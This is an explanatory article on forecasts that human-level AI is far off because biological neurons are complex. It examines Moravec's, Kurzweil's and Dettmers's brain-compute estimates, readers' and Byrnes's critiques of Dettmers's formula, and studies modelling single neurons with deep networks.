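# Long AI timelines based on the complexity of biological neurons

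## Neurons, computing power and the forecasts being disputed

The neuron complexity argument is that human-level AI is far off, or impossible, because biological neurons are so complex. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. People who make the argument point out that a single brain cell is far more complicated than a unit in an artificial neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI. Some conclude that machines will need many more decades, or even centuries, to catch up, and a few conclude that they never will.

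From the 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and when an affordable computer would perform as many. They arrived at dates in the first half of the twenty-first century. Many of the long-timeline forecasts are replies from critics who thought both men had badly underestimated the brain.

### What a neuron does, and what an artificial unit does

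The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that bring signals in (the dendrites), and one long fibre that carries signals out (the axon), according to Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The axon splits at its far end, and its tips meet other neurons at synapses, contacts with a very thin gap between the two cells. Most synapses are on the receiving cell's dendrites.

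Neurons signal through changes in the voltage across their membranes. A neuron maintains this voltage by keeping different concentrations of charged particles inside and outside the membrane. When a signal reaches the tip of an axon, the tip can release chemicals that drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other side. The receptors open channels in the membrane, charged particles flow through, and the voltage in that patch of dendrite rises or falls. A synapse can thus make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. These small voltage changes spread to the cell body, and if the voltage there crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its own axon to the next set of synapses.

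Neuroscientists often describe the strength of a synapse with a single number, its weight. Weights change depending on past activity on both sides of the synapse, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

This account leaves out a lot. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and affect whole groups of cells, some neurons have direct electrical contacts, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may also take part. The most important omission for this dispute is the dendritic spike, an electrical event within a dendrite. Dendritic spikes let a branch transform its inputs before they reach the cell body, so the neuron does more than add its inputs together.

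A unit in an artificial network does little else. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

If the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2 and the weights are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.7. A common choice for f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit outputs 0.7. Training adjusts the weights but not f. The unit loosely resembles a biological neuron. Its weights stand in for synapses, and its output is usually likened to a neuron's firing rate rather than to a single spike. It has no branches, chemistry or timing within a spike.

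### Counting the brain's operations

Forecasters today usually compare brains with computers in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, a graphics chip then selling for around $10,000, could do about 10^14 FLOP/s (a hundred trillion), and that Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17. A computer must also store enough data and move it quickly enough, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Older forecasts also used other units, such as "calculations per second" or MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which convert to FLOP/s only roughly.

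A brain-compute estimate is a figure in FLOP/s for the computing power thought sufficient to do what a human brain does. The quickest way to get one is to count signals at synapses:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil assumed 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection. That gives 10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He implicitly set the last factor in the formula to one.

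Others used the same formula with different numbers. Carlsmith recounts that in 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second to get 10^16. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark got 10^15 by assuming 10,000 connections per neuron but only about one firing per second. Across the literature, such estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17. Agreement among them is weak evidence because they use the same method, mainly with different inputs, and would all be wrong if the method were wrong.

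Kurzweil's 200 per second is almost certainly too high as an average. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005) gives the same rate as a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which looks more like a connection's maximum rate than its average rate. Recordings from living brains mostly show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. The brain's energy use also suggests a lower average. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 signal per synapse per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second.

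Correcting the firing rates lowers the estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. Critics dispute a different factor, the number of operations per synaptic signal, which Kurzweil left at one. A single addition can represent a signal that merely adds a fixed amount to the neuron's voltage. If the dendrite processes the signal in a more complicated way, representing it may take hundreds or thousands of operations, and the total grows in proportion.

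Kurzweil had considered this in the 2005 book, which allows 1,000 calculations per signal to capture complex interactions in the dendrites and elsewhere. That raises the figure to 10^19 calculations per second. But Kurzweil thought that much detail might be necessary only for "uploading" a particular person, also called whole brain emulation, which means making a computer model of that person's brain detailed enough to behave as the brain would. For a machine with human abilities, the book gives 10^14 to 10^16. Part of the support comes from models that reproduce what a brain region does without reproducing its cells. One such model needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The brain areas responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by a thousand gives 10^14.

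### From a figure to a date

Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computing power also scales up from one part of the brain, without counting synapses. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose job is comparatively well understood. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

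As a rough check, Moravec compared his brain estimate with Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did work equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, one-thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison shows little more than that the estimate is plausible.

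Moravec based the date on the price of computing. He plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900, saw that performance in the late 1990s was doubling about every 12 months, and projected that machines of the required power would cost $1,000 in the 2020s. That date was for hardware, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to take longer, with machines running at 100 trillion instructions per second starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

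The estimate had changed considerably by then. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls a figure of 10^12 in the early 1970s, from comparing switching operations in brains and circuits. In the mid-1980s the retina method, scaled by number of neurons, gave 10^13 and led to a forecast of a $10,000 computer with that power by about 2020 or 2030. Neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, so scaling by volume instead raised the figure to 10^14. The forecast date hardly changed, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

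Kurzweil's dates show the opposite pattern. In an early essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he already used the figure of 2 × 10^16 for the brain and expected a personal "neural computer" to reach it in 2012, assuming that such machines would improve a thousandfold every seven and a half years. In the 2001 essay he kept the figure but changed the growth assumption, which moved the date eleven years later, with a $1,000 machine of that power expected around 2023.

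The 2005 book uses a working figure of 10^16. Its trend line projected that $1,000 would buy this much computing power in 2025, which Kurzweil brought forward to about 2020 by assuming specialised chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. Kurzweil said plainly that hardware alone would not be enough. The software would take about a decade longer and would come largely from working out how the brain works, so the book's date for human-level AI is 2029. Kurzweil's test for this was a strict version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

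Kurzweil forecasts the singularity separately, for 2045. In these debates the word usually means a runaway advance after machines exceed human intelligence, but Kurzweil uses it more specifically for people merging with AI and multiplying their own intelligence many times over. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date to a projection of hardware. On Kurzweil's figures, all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much computing power, and the world would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could find no clear reason why a factor of a billion should mark the singularity, since the same projection has new machines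 matching all human brains in the early 2030s. This objection seems right. The 2045 date depends on the choice of threshold as well as on a count of synapses, and showing that it is too early for the singularity does not show that human-level AI will be late.

Kurzweil has kept both dates. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, published in 2024, repeats 2029 and 2045.

### Three routes from complex neurons to a late date

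Kurzweil faced the objection from complexity as early as 2000, when Edward Rothstein suggested in *Information Technology Symposium*, a printed discussion, that the brain might be "many orders of magnitude more intricate" than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil answered that an error by a factor of a thousand would add nine years to his forecast, and a factor of a billion only twenty-six. His figures depend on computing power continuing to double in a little under a year. He also treated complexity purely as a shortage of computing power, which is only one of the ways critics have used it.

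One argument for long AI timelines is that the brain performs far more operations than a simple count suggests because its neurons are complex, so computers will take far longer to match it. In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^21 FLOP/s and judged a singularity unlikely this century. This kind of argument produces a date, which anyone can recalculate using a different estimate for the brain or a different rate of growth in computing power.

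One argument for long timelines is that the brain will take a long time to understand. On this view, the brain is the obvious model for human-level AI software, but neuroscientists keep finding another level of detail beneath each one they uncover. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued this way in a 2011 article disputing Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument step by step. Faster chips do not directly answer the objection.

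Some sceptics hold that no digital computer, however fast, can reproduce what the brain does. Carlsmith, who assumes the opposite, lists the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis among them. This view supports a forecast of "never" rather than a particular date.

All three arguments depend on some form of the premise that an AI needs as much computation or detail as the brain to do what the brain does, which can be called the matching assumption. Dettmers's conclusion holds only if the machine must perform about as many operations as the brain. Allen's holds only if an AI's builders must first learn, in comparable detail, how the brain works, or find something equivalent. The claim of impossibility holds only if a machine that cannot reproduce the brain's processes must also fail at what those processes achieve.

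Moravec and Kurzweil also used the brain as a benchmark, but for a machine that would match its functions without simulating its cells. Moravec's estimate works out at about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded in his 1998 paper is probably too few to simulate a real one. In remarks published by Edge, he said that imitating every neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot", and would rule out more efficient methods of getting the same result. But with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, nobody would have to invent those methods.

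Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in the only bridge you know of. If it has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge, but far fewer might also be enough. Moravec and Kurzweil needed only a number that was large enough. Forecasts that infer a late date from the complexity of neurons need the stronger claim that AI could not be built with much less computing power than the estimate.

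## How a 2015 calculation reached 10^21 operations per second

The figure of 10^21 FLOP/s comes from *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, which Dettmers published in July 2015. Kurzweil's simplest estimate counted one calculation for each signal arriving at a synapse. Dettmers's formula works out to 6,250 per signal, which accounts for most of the difference between the two totals.

Dettmers worked on deep learning, the training of artificial networks with many layers, and had built systems that spread this training across clusters of graphics chips. He had not yet started a PhD. He planned the post as the first of three on neuroscience and psychology, and hoped it would reach computer scientists, who he thought often misunderstood the brain.

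He complained that Kurzweil's neuroscience was out of date. He assumed that knowledge in the field doubles about every year, which would mean that in 2005 Kurzweil had less than 1 percent of what neuroscientists knew by 2015. Even if that is right, it doesn't tell us whether the estimate should go up or down, since new findings can also show that a process matters less than people thought. His argument depends instead on a model of a single neuron.

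### A neuron as a small convolutional network

A convolutional network is a type of artificial neural network used mostly for images. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. A filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives a high total wherever the image contains one. A fixed function then turns negative totals into zero. Many networks follow this with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the output changes little when an object shifts by a few pixels.

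A 3 × 3 filter takes nine multiplications at each position, so applying it to an image of a million pixels takes about nine million. In general, the number of multiplications is the size of the input times the size of the filter, and most of the 10^21 comes from a product of this kind.

Dettmers used a neuroscience model of the neuron called the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model. The basic version filters a neuron's inputs (the linear step), converts the result into a firing rate (the nonlinear step) and then produces spikes at random at about that rate (the Poisson step). He used an extended version that gives the dendrites their own filter. He wrote that other models would have worked too, but that this one is very close to deep learning, which makes the comparison easy.

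In Dettmers's model, each synapse acts as a weight, as in an ordinary artificial network, and the charge that enters there spreads along the branches of the dendrite. The model treats this spreading as a convolution, with a filter that covers the branches, the dendrites and a few moments of time. The result passes to the cell body, where a second filter combines inputs over time alone. If the total is high enough, the neuron usually fires. Dettmers compares the occasional failures to dropout, a training method that switches off some of a network's units at random.

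The extra filter accounts for dendritic spikes. If dendrites were passive cables, as older models assumed, one filter and one nonlinear step would describe the whole neuron. A dendritic spike starts when the voltage in a branch reaches a critical level. The pulse runs through the dendritic tree and opens channels, which greatly strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches. It may set off a full spike at the cell body, at once or a split second later, or fade out first. The branch therefore applies its own threshold before the cell body applies another. With two rounds of filtering and thresholds, a single neuron begins to resemble a network with two convolutional layers.

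Dettmers also compares the boost that a dendritic spike gives neighbouring branches to max-pooling. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because max-pooling discards the smaller values while a dendritic spike raises them. A reader called Rick raised a more serious objection. He thought a neuron was more like one filter at one position than a convolutional layer, which applies many filters across a whole image. Dettmers agreed that a single filter was the best interpretation and said this would change the estimate, but he thought the overall point still held.

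The post describes a way to compute how charge spreads through a neuron that takes fewer operations than convolution. People who simulate brains write differential equations for the process and solve them with Euler's method. They take the neuron's current state, work out how fast it is changing, and step forward by a fraction of a second. Dettmers calls this very efficient, and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution anyway, because deep learning has good methods for learning a filter's weights from data, and he thought a model that could not learn would never form memories. That is a sensible reason to use convolution in an AI, but a poor reason to use its operation count to estimate the least computation a brain could need.

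### The formula, factor by factor

The post arrives at its total by multiplying four quantities:

operations per second = 8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10^21

The first factor is the number of neurons in the brain, and the second is the number of times per second that each neuron cycles through receiving and firing. The first bracket is the input from 10,000 synapses on each neuron over five time steps. The second bracket is the dendritic filter, with five branches on each of 50 dendrites over five time steps.

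The bracketed terms equal 50,000 and 1,250. Multiplying them gives 62.5 million operations per neuron per cycle, or 12.5 billion per second. At that rate, a V100, the $10,000 graphics chip from Carlsmith's comparison, could match 8,000 neurons.

Dettmers based the number of time steps on human perception. He noted that people need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, and reasoned that the information must build up inside neurons over that period. At 30 frames per second, the speed of ordinary video, this is between 2.4 and 6 frames, and he settled on five. He had no direct estimate of how long charge lingers in a dendrite.

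A time step of one video frame, about 33 milliseconds, also fits badly with the factor of 200, because a neuron that goes through 200 cycles a second takes only five milliseconds for each. If the step is 33 milliseconds, the neuron goes through 30 cycles a second and the total falls to 1.6 × 10^20. If the step is five milliseconds, it takes 33 steps to cover the same stretch of time, and the total rises to 4.8 × 10^22. These totals differ by a factor of about 300 because the length of the step enters the formula three times, once through the rate and once through each bracket. Halving the step therefore multiplies the estimate by eight.

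### Why Dettmers called it a lower bound

Dettmers presents 10^21 as a minimum because the model covers little beyond electrical signalling and the basic chemistry of the synapse. Much of what it omits involves proteins. Some signalling molecules set off a chain of reactions among proteins inside the receiving cell, which can create or remove synapses, or activate a gene whose product the neuron builds into its membrane. These changes take minutes to hours. Dettmers compares them to a network whose units could each download new software for the task at hand.

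The model also leaves out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical contacts between neurons, the mushroom-shaped spines on which synapses sit, and processing at the tips of the axon. It omits signals that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, which Dettmers thought might almost double the complexity. It also omits learning, because nobody knew what algorithm the brain uses for it. Dettmers had no reliable mathematics for several of these processes, and thought others were too complicated or too specialised for the post.

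At least one of the post's biological claims is less well established than the post suggests. Dettmers wrote that neurons alter their own genome from day to day to suit their current work. When a reader asked for papers, he offered one that was mostly about chemical marks on DNA, which change how active a gene is without rewriting its sequence.

In November 2017 Dettmers was still telling readers that the post offered a lower bound and made no prediction. But leaving things out guarantees a lower bound only if the calculation counts the fewest possible operations for everything it includes. The formula uses convolution to model the spread of charge, although the post itself mentions a method that needs fewer operations. The omissions lower the total and the use of convolution raises it, and nobody can tell from the post alone which effect is larger.

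A rate of 10^21 operations per second is already close to a physical limit for the brain itself. Dirk Bruere, another reader, brought up Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough for about 6 × 10^21 erasures a second if it worked at the limit, which Bruere thought very unlikely. At 10^21 operations per second, it could erase only about six bits per operation. Dettmers expected proteins and genes to add further orders of magnitude, which would put the brain past the limit unless its computation erased almost no information. A digital simulation of the brain could still need 10^21 FLOP/s or more, since a simulation can easily take more operations than the thing it simulates.

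### Checking the formula against the post's own figures

Before deriving the formula, Dettmers lists reference numbers for the adult brain, including about 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites. The formula implies far more of both, because it assumes 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites each. That makes 860 trillion synapses, 86 times the listed figure, and 4.3 trillion dendrites, 14 times the listed figure. The formula's synapse count is more believable than the listed one, because 860 trillion is within the range Carlsmith settled on and 10 trillion is well below it.

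The formula also wrongly uses the same values for every neuron. About 50 billion of the 86 billion are granule cells, very small neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. According to the post itself, a granule cell has about four dendrites and receives about 15 synapses, but the formula uses 50 dendrites and 10,000 synapses.

Witali Dunin-Barkowski, a reader who knew the cerebellum in some detail, pointed out that dividing 10^21 operations per second among roughly 10^11 neurons gives each granule cell 10^10 operations per second. A granule cell has around 500 synapses, most of them outgoing, and fires about ten times a second on average, so he put the realistic number below 10^4. Dettmers replied that these were errors and promised to fix them within days, but the post still gives 1.075 × 10^21.

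Correcting this mistake changes the total much less than one might expect. The post has separate figures for granule cells and for Purkinje cells, the large neurons that collect the granule cells' output, so the same method can be applied to each type. For neurons in the cerebrum, which has about a quarter of the brain's neurons, the post gives a range of 5,000 to 15,000 synapses but no filter size. The table uses the formula's general values for these neurons, and 200 cycles per second for all types.

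| Type of neuron | Number | Synapses × time steps | Branches × dendrites × time steps | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granule | 50 billion | 15 × 5 | 3 × 4 × 5 | 4.5 × 10^16 |
| Purkinje | 100 million | 100,000 × 5 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cerebral | 21.5 billion | 10,000 × 5 | 5 × 50 × 5 | 2.7 × 10^20 |

The sum is 7.7 × 10^20 operations per second. About 14 billion neurons fit none of the three rows, and counting them as cerebral neurons would raise the sum to 9.5 × 10^20, which is still near 10^21. Roughly two-thirds of the sum comes from Purkinje cells, which are about one neuron in 860, and less than 0.01 percent comes from granule cells, which are more than half of all neurons.

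Dettmers wrote that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation while the cerebrum carries out almost all of its important functions, which makes it hard to estimate how much computation intelligence requires. He anticipated this problem and answered that the cerebellum contributes to abstract thought and non-verbal intelligence as well as to movement. In a comment on the post, Jayeson Lee-Steere pointed out that a person can have human-level intelligence without a cerebellum. That objection alone would only reduce the estimate to 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second, the figure for the cerebral neurons.

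Purkinje cells account for most of the estimated total because the method multiplies synapses by branches. A Purkinje cell has ten times as many synapses as a typical cerebral neuron and 40 times as many branches, so the estimate for each cell is 400 times as many operations per second. This more than makes up for the small number of Purkinje cells.

The estimate depends heavily on this multiplication, as the post's list of reference numbers shows. By the post's figures, Purkinje cells alone have 10 trillion synapses, the entire listed total. Together with the granule cells, they also have all 300 billion dendrites, which leaves none for the cerebrum. These two types of cell account for about 5 × 10^20 operations per second. If the same synapses and dendrites were spread evenly over 86 billion neurons, with five branches per dendrite, the method would give about 9 × 10^17, more than 500 times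 less.

### Whether to multiply synapses by branches

A reader named Herbert asked why the two brackets should be multiplied. A program could compute the state of a Purkinje cell's dendrites once per time step, for all the incoming signals together. That would take on the order of 100,000 operations for the synapses and another 10,000 for the branches. Multiplying the numbers implies that the program must follow the input from every synapse through every branch separately. Herbert wrote that if the brackets were added instead, the estimate would depend mostly on the number of synapses and the firing rate, and would be close to Kurzweil's.

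Dettmers answered that a convolution takes this many operations. If the input measures N × M and the filter n × m, the number of operations grows with N × M × n × m. Herbert replied that the dendritic tree does not have that structure. A synapse sits on one branch and directly affects the voltage only there, and the diffusion filter does not depend on the number of synapses. Dettmers conceded that this was "problematic in my model". He called the approximation ugly but fair, and saw no better way to fit neurons, deep learning and digital computers into one model.

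Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, analyzed the formula in more detail in 2021. Byrnes explained that the multiplication means that, for each neuron at each moment, the program pairs every synapse with every branch, and each of the synapse's last five states with each of the branch's last five. It then performs at least one operation for every combination.

Most of those combinations pair a synapse with a branch elsewhere on the cell. Byrnes allowed that distant parts of a neuron can influence each other, but argued that a program could calculate one dendrite's effect on another from some overall measure, such as whether the first is spiking, and ignore the state of each synapse on it. The program would process the synapses first and then combine their effects branch by branch. For the average neuron in the formula, this takes 10,000 + 250 operations instead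 of 10,000 × 250, or about 240 times fewer. The same change to the figures in the table cuts the Purkinje cells' share of the total from two-thirds to about 5 percent.

Byrnes also objected to the way the formula handles the past. Five time steps for the synapses and five for the branches make 25 combinations of moments, but a simulation has no need to go back over them. It can keep a set of state variables for the neuron and update them at each step. Take a voltage that loses a tenth of its value per step:

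new voltage = 0.9 × old voltage + new input

One multiplication and one addition are enough to account for all the inputs so far, because the old voltage already includes the decayed effects of earlier ones. This reduces the factor of 25 to about one. Euler's method, which Dettmers described but chose not to use, works the same way.

Takayuki Muranushi had earlier disputed how the post counted time steps, in a comment that used the post's own reasoning. Dettmers had justified a 3 × 4 filter by saying that a convolution over two dimensions is the same as a convolution over one followed by a convolution over the other. Muranushi wrote that, if so, a program can store the result of the first pass and run the second on it, which takes 3 + 4 operations instead of 3 × 4. Separating the time steps this way, while still multiplying synapses by branches, gave 4.4 × 10^19.

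Another reader, Daniel Smith, pointed out that the equivalence holds only for separable filters, those that split exactly into one filter per dimension. If the dendritic filter is separable, the operation counts should be added, so the post's total is too high. If it is not, multiplying them may be correct, but the post's justification is wrong. Dettmers thanked Smith and said he would update the mathematics.

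Finally, Byrnes argued that at a typical moment, most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds, so a well-written program can skip them. Byrnes estimated that this reduces the computation by about a factor of ten.

The three corrections multiply to roughly 60,000, and Byrnes gave the combined reduction as about 50,000. He asked readers not to divide 10^21 by this number and call the result his estimate. He was arguing only against that figure, and he had no opinion on how much computation it really takes to simulate a brain, deferring instead to Carlsmith's survey. His caution is justified, because dividing would leave each synapse and each branch with about one operation per time step, and Byrnes did not show that one is enough. A branch that transforms its inputs in some complicated way could take many more.

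Byrnes acknowledged that he had no experience simulating neurons. In a note added in December 2025, he withdrew his support for many details in the opening part of his reply, which discussed how much computing brain-like algorithms need. He had written that part when he was new to neuroscience. He stood by his criticism of the formula and was more confident in it than he had been in 2021.

### The factor of 200

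Dettmers follows Kurzweil in taking the average neuron's firing rate to be 200 per second, and elsewhere says that most neurons receive inputs and fire 50 to 1,000 times a second. An average of 200 is far too high, as it was in Kurzweil's count. The formula would give 5.4 × 10^19 operations per second if each neuron fired ten times a second, and 5.4 × 10^18 if each fired once a second.

The comments contain two possible defences. When a reader objected that the brain's connections do not all work at once, Dettmers agreed that neurons are never all active at the same instant but said that they are over the course of a second. That would be true even if each neuron fired only once a second, so it does not support the figure of 200. He made a stronger argument in his answer to Herbert, which was that dendrites process information even when they do not fire, so firing rates measure only part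 of the work being done.

On this view, the 200 is better read as the number of times per second that a simulation must update each neuron, whether or not it fires. Byrnes read it that way and accepted one update every five milliseconds as about right. The low firing rate then matters because it leaves synapses silent, and a program can skip those. A critic can lower the estimate by objecting to the 200 or by skipping silent synapses, but making both reductions in full would count much of the same inactivity twice.

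### The cost of a model and the power of the thing modelled

Even with all its factors corrected, the formula would give the computation needed to run a certain model of the brain. A reader called Anton argued that this is different from the brain's computing power, and gave the example of a transistor. Simulating the electrons flowing through one transistor in detail takes a great deal of computation. Multiplying that amount by the number of transistors in a processor gives an enormous number that doesn't measure how much the processor can compute.

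Dettmers thought this "quite right", but in another exchange he answered the comparison with electronics. He argued that the diffusion of electrons in a chip carries no information that the chip uses in its calculations, whereas the movement of charge in a dendrite carries information that the neuron does use. This is a fair reason to count dendritic spikes and ignore electron diffusion, but it doesn't show that every branch should be counted as performing an operation for every synapse at every time step.

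He also told Anton that removing 90 percent of an artificial network's parameters can leave all of its abilities intact. Much of the processing in such a network is therefore useless in some sense, and he suspected the same of the brain. He still wanted to count this processing, because he thought both systems have to go through useless processing to find the useful kind. If that search is part of learning, it falls outside the formula, which covers only how signals pass through the neuron.

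## How complex one neuron is, and whether an AI has to match it

Dettmers's formula overstated the computation needed to model a dendrite, but he was right that dendrites do more than carry charge to the cell body. Neuroscientists have gathered better evidence of this since 2015, and some of it at first seemed to support an estimate as high as his.

### What recordings from dendrites show

Dettmers dates the change in thinking to 2013. Neuroscientists already knew that dendrites could spike, but not whether the spikes mattered for processing information. To find out, they had to attach a tiny clamp to a dendrite, which was hard to see even with a computer and a special microscope to guide them. Only a few teams in the world could do this. One of them, Spencer Smith and colleagues, recorded from dendrites in the visual cortex of living mice while showing the animals patterns at different angles.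 The dendrites spiked more for some angles than for others, and when the researchers suppressed these spikes, the voltage at the cell body became less selective for angle.

Dendritic spikes also seem to be common. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Moore and colleagues in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep, and ten times as often while the animals explored. Moore's team suggested that these spikes might account for most of the energy brain tissue uses. A brain has little energy to spare, so if that is right, the spikes probably do something important.

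In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual kind of dendritic spike in human neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. Most spikes are all-or-nothing, but according to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, the ones Gidon's team found are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrink as the input gets stronger. A dendrite that behaves this way can respond to either of two groups of inputs but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or (XOR).

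A single artificial unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot do this. The threshold θ cannot be negative, because the unit must stay silent when both inputs are off. The weights w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ, because the unit must respond to either input alone. But then their sum is also greater than θ, so the unit responds when both inputs are on.

A small network has no such trouble. If f turns negative totals into zero, as before, then

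output = f(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × f(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. That takes two units and a weighted sum of their outputs. Gidon's result therefore rules out the idea that a human neuron is equivalent to one artificial unit, but the missing ability costs only a few extra operations.

Human neurons may also have more of these semi-independent parts than other animals' neurons do. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, another review, describes simulations in which a human cell could have about 25 separate dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat cell.

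### A deep network trained to imitate one cell

Counting the things a dendrite can do doesn't give a figure in FLOP/s. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) took a more direct approach by training artificial networks to predict a neuron's output from its input and looking for the smallest network that did it well.

No one can yet control all the inputs to a living neuron and record its response, so the researchers used a detailed simulation of a large cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into many compartments and gives them 12 types of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. They fed random signals into the simulated cell through 1,278 inputs. The network had to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

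They scored the spike predictions by AUC, the chance that the network rates a random moment with a spike higher than a random moment without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They first tried a textbook "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has no dendrites and spikes when the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) scored 0.997.

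The layer 5 cell was much harder to model. Ordinary networks failed at every width and depth the researchers tried. They succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which slides its filters along a stretch of time the way an image network slides them across a picture. It had seven layers with 128 channels each, scored 0.991 and explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

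Most of that depth came from NMDA receptors, one type of receptor at the cell's synapses. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the voltage around it, so the effect of a signal at one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current is also slow, which lets signals interact over tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell just as well. The cell still had its other ion channels and could produce calcium spikes in its dendrites, but these added comparatively little depth.

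They also simulated a single branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses. Four hidden units were enough to reproduce its effect on the cell body. One of the four learned to respond when signals arrived in sequence from the far end of the branch towards the cell body, a preference earlier experimenters had found in real dendrites.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. The first layer has 1,278 inputs, 35 time steps and 128 filters, so it needs 5.7 million multiplications (1,278 × 35 × 128). The other six layers add 3.4 million. Carlsmith rounds the total to 10 million multiplications per millisecond. Each comes with an addition, so one neuron takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and a brain of 10^11 neurons takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

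That figure is twice Dettmers's and comes from a method unrelated to his formula. But both figures depend equally heavily on the use of convolution.

### The same cell with far fewer parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was only an upper bound. They had tried two types of network and thought a wider search would probably find a smaller one. They released their data so that others could look.

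Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, did so. Their model, the ELM neuron, has about 20 memory units, each holding one number that fades at its own rate:

new memory = κ × old memory + λ × (1 − κ) × update

Here κ sets how slowly the unit's value decays, and λ sets how strongly the unit responds. A unit with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps about 96 percent of its value from one millisecond to the next. A small network with one hidden layer computes the updates from the inputs and the current memories. The memories then determine the predicted voltage and the chance of a spike.

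A convolutional network has no memory of this kind, so it must use a long window of past inputs. The ELM neuron keeps a running state instead, much as Byrnes suggested when he objected to Dettmers's 25 combinations of time steps. It used 53,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev's team had treated as good enough, while the convolutional network used about 10 million.

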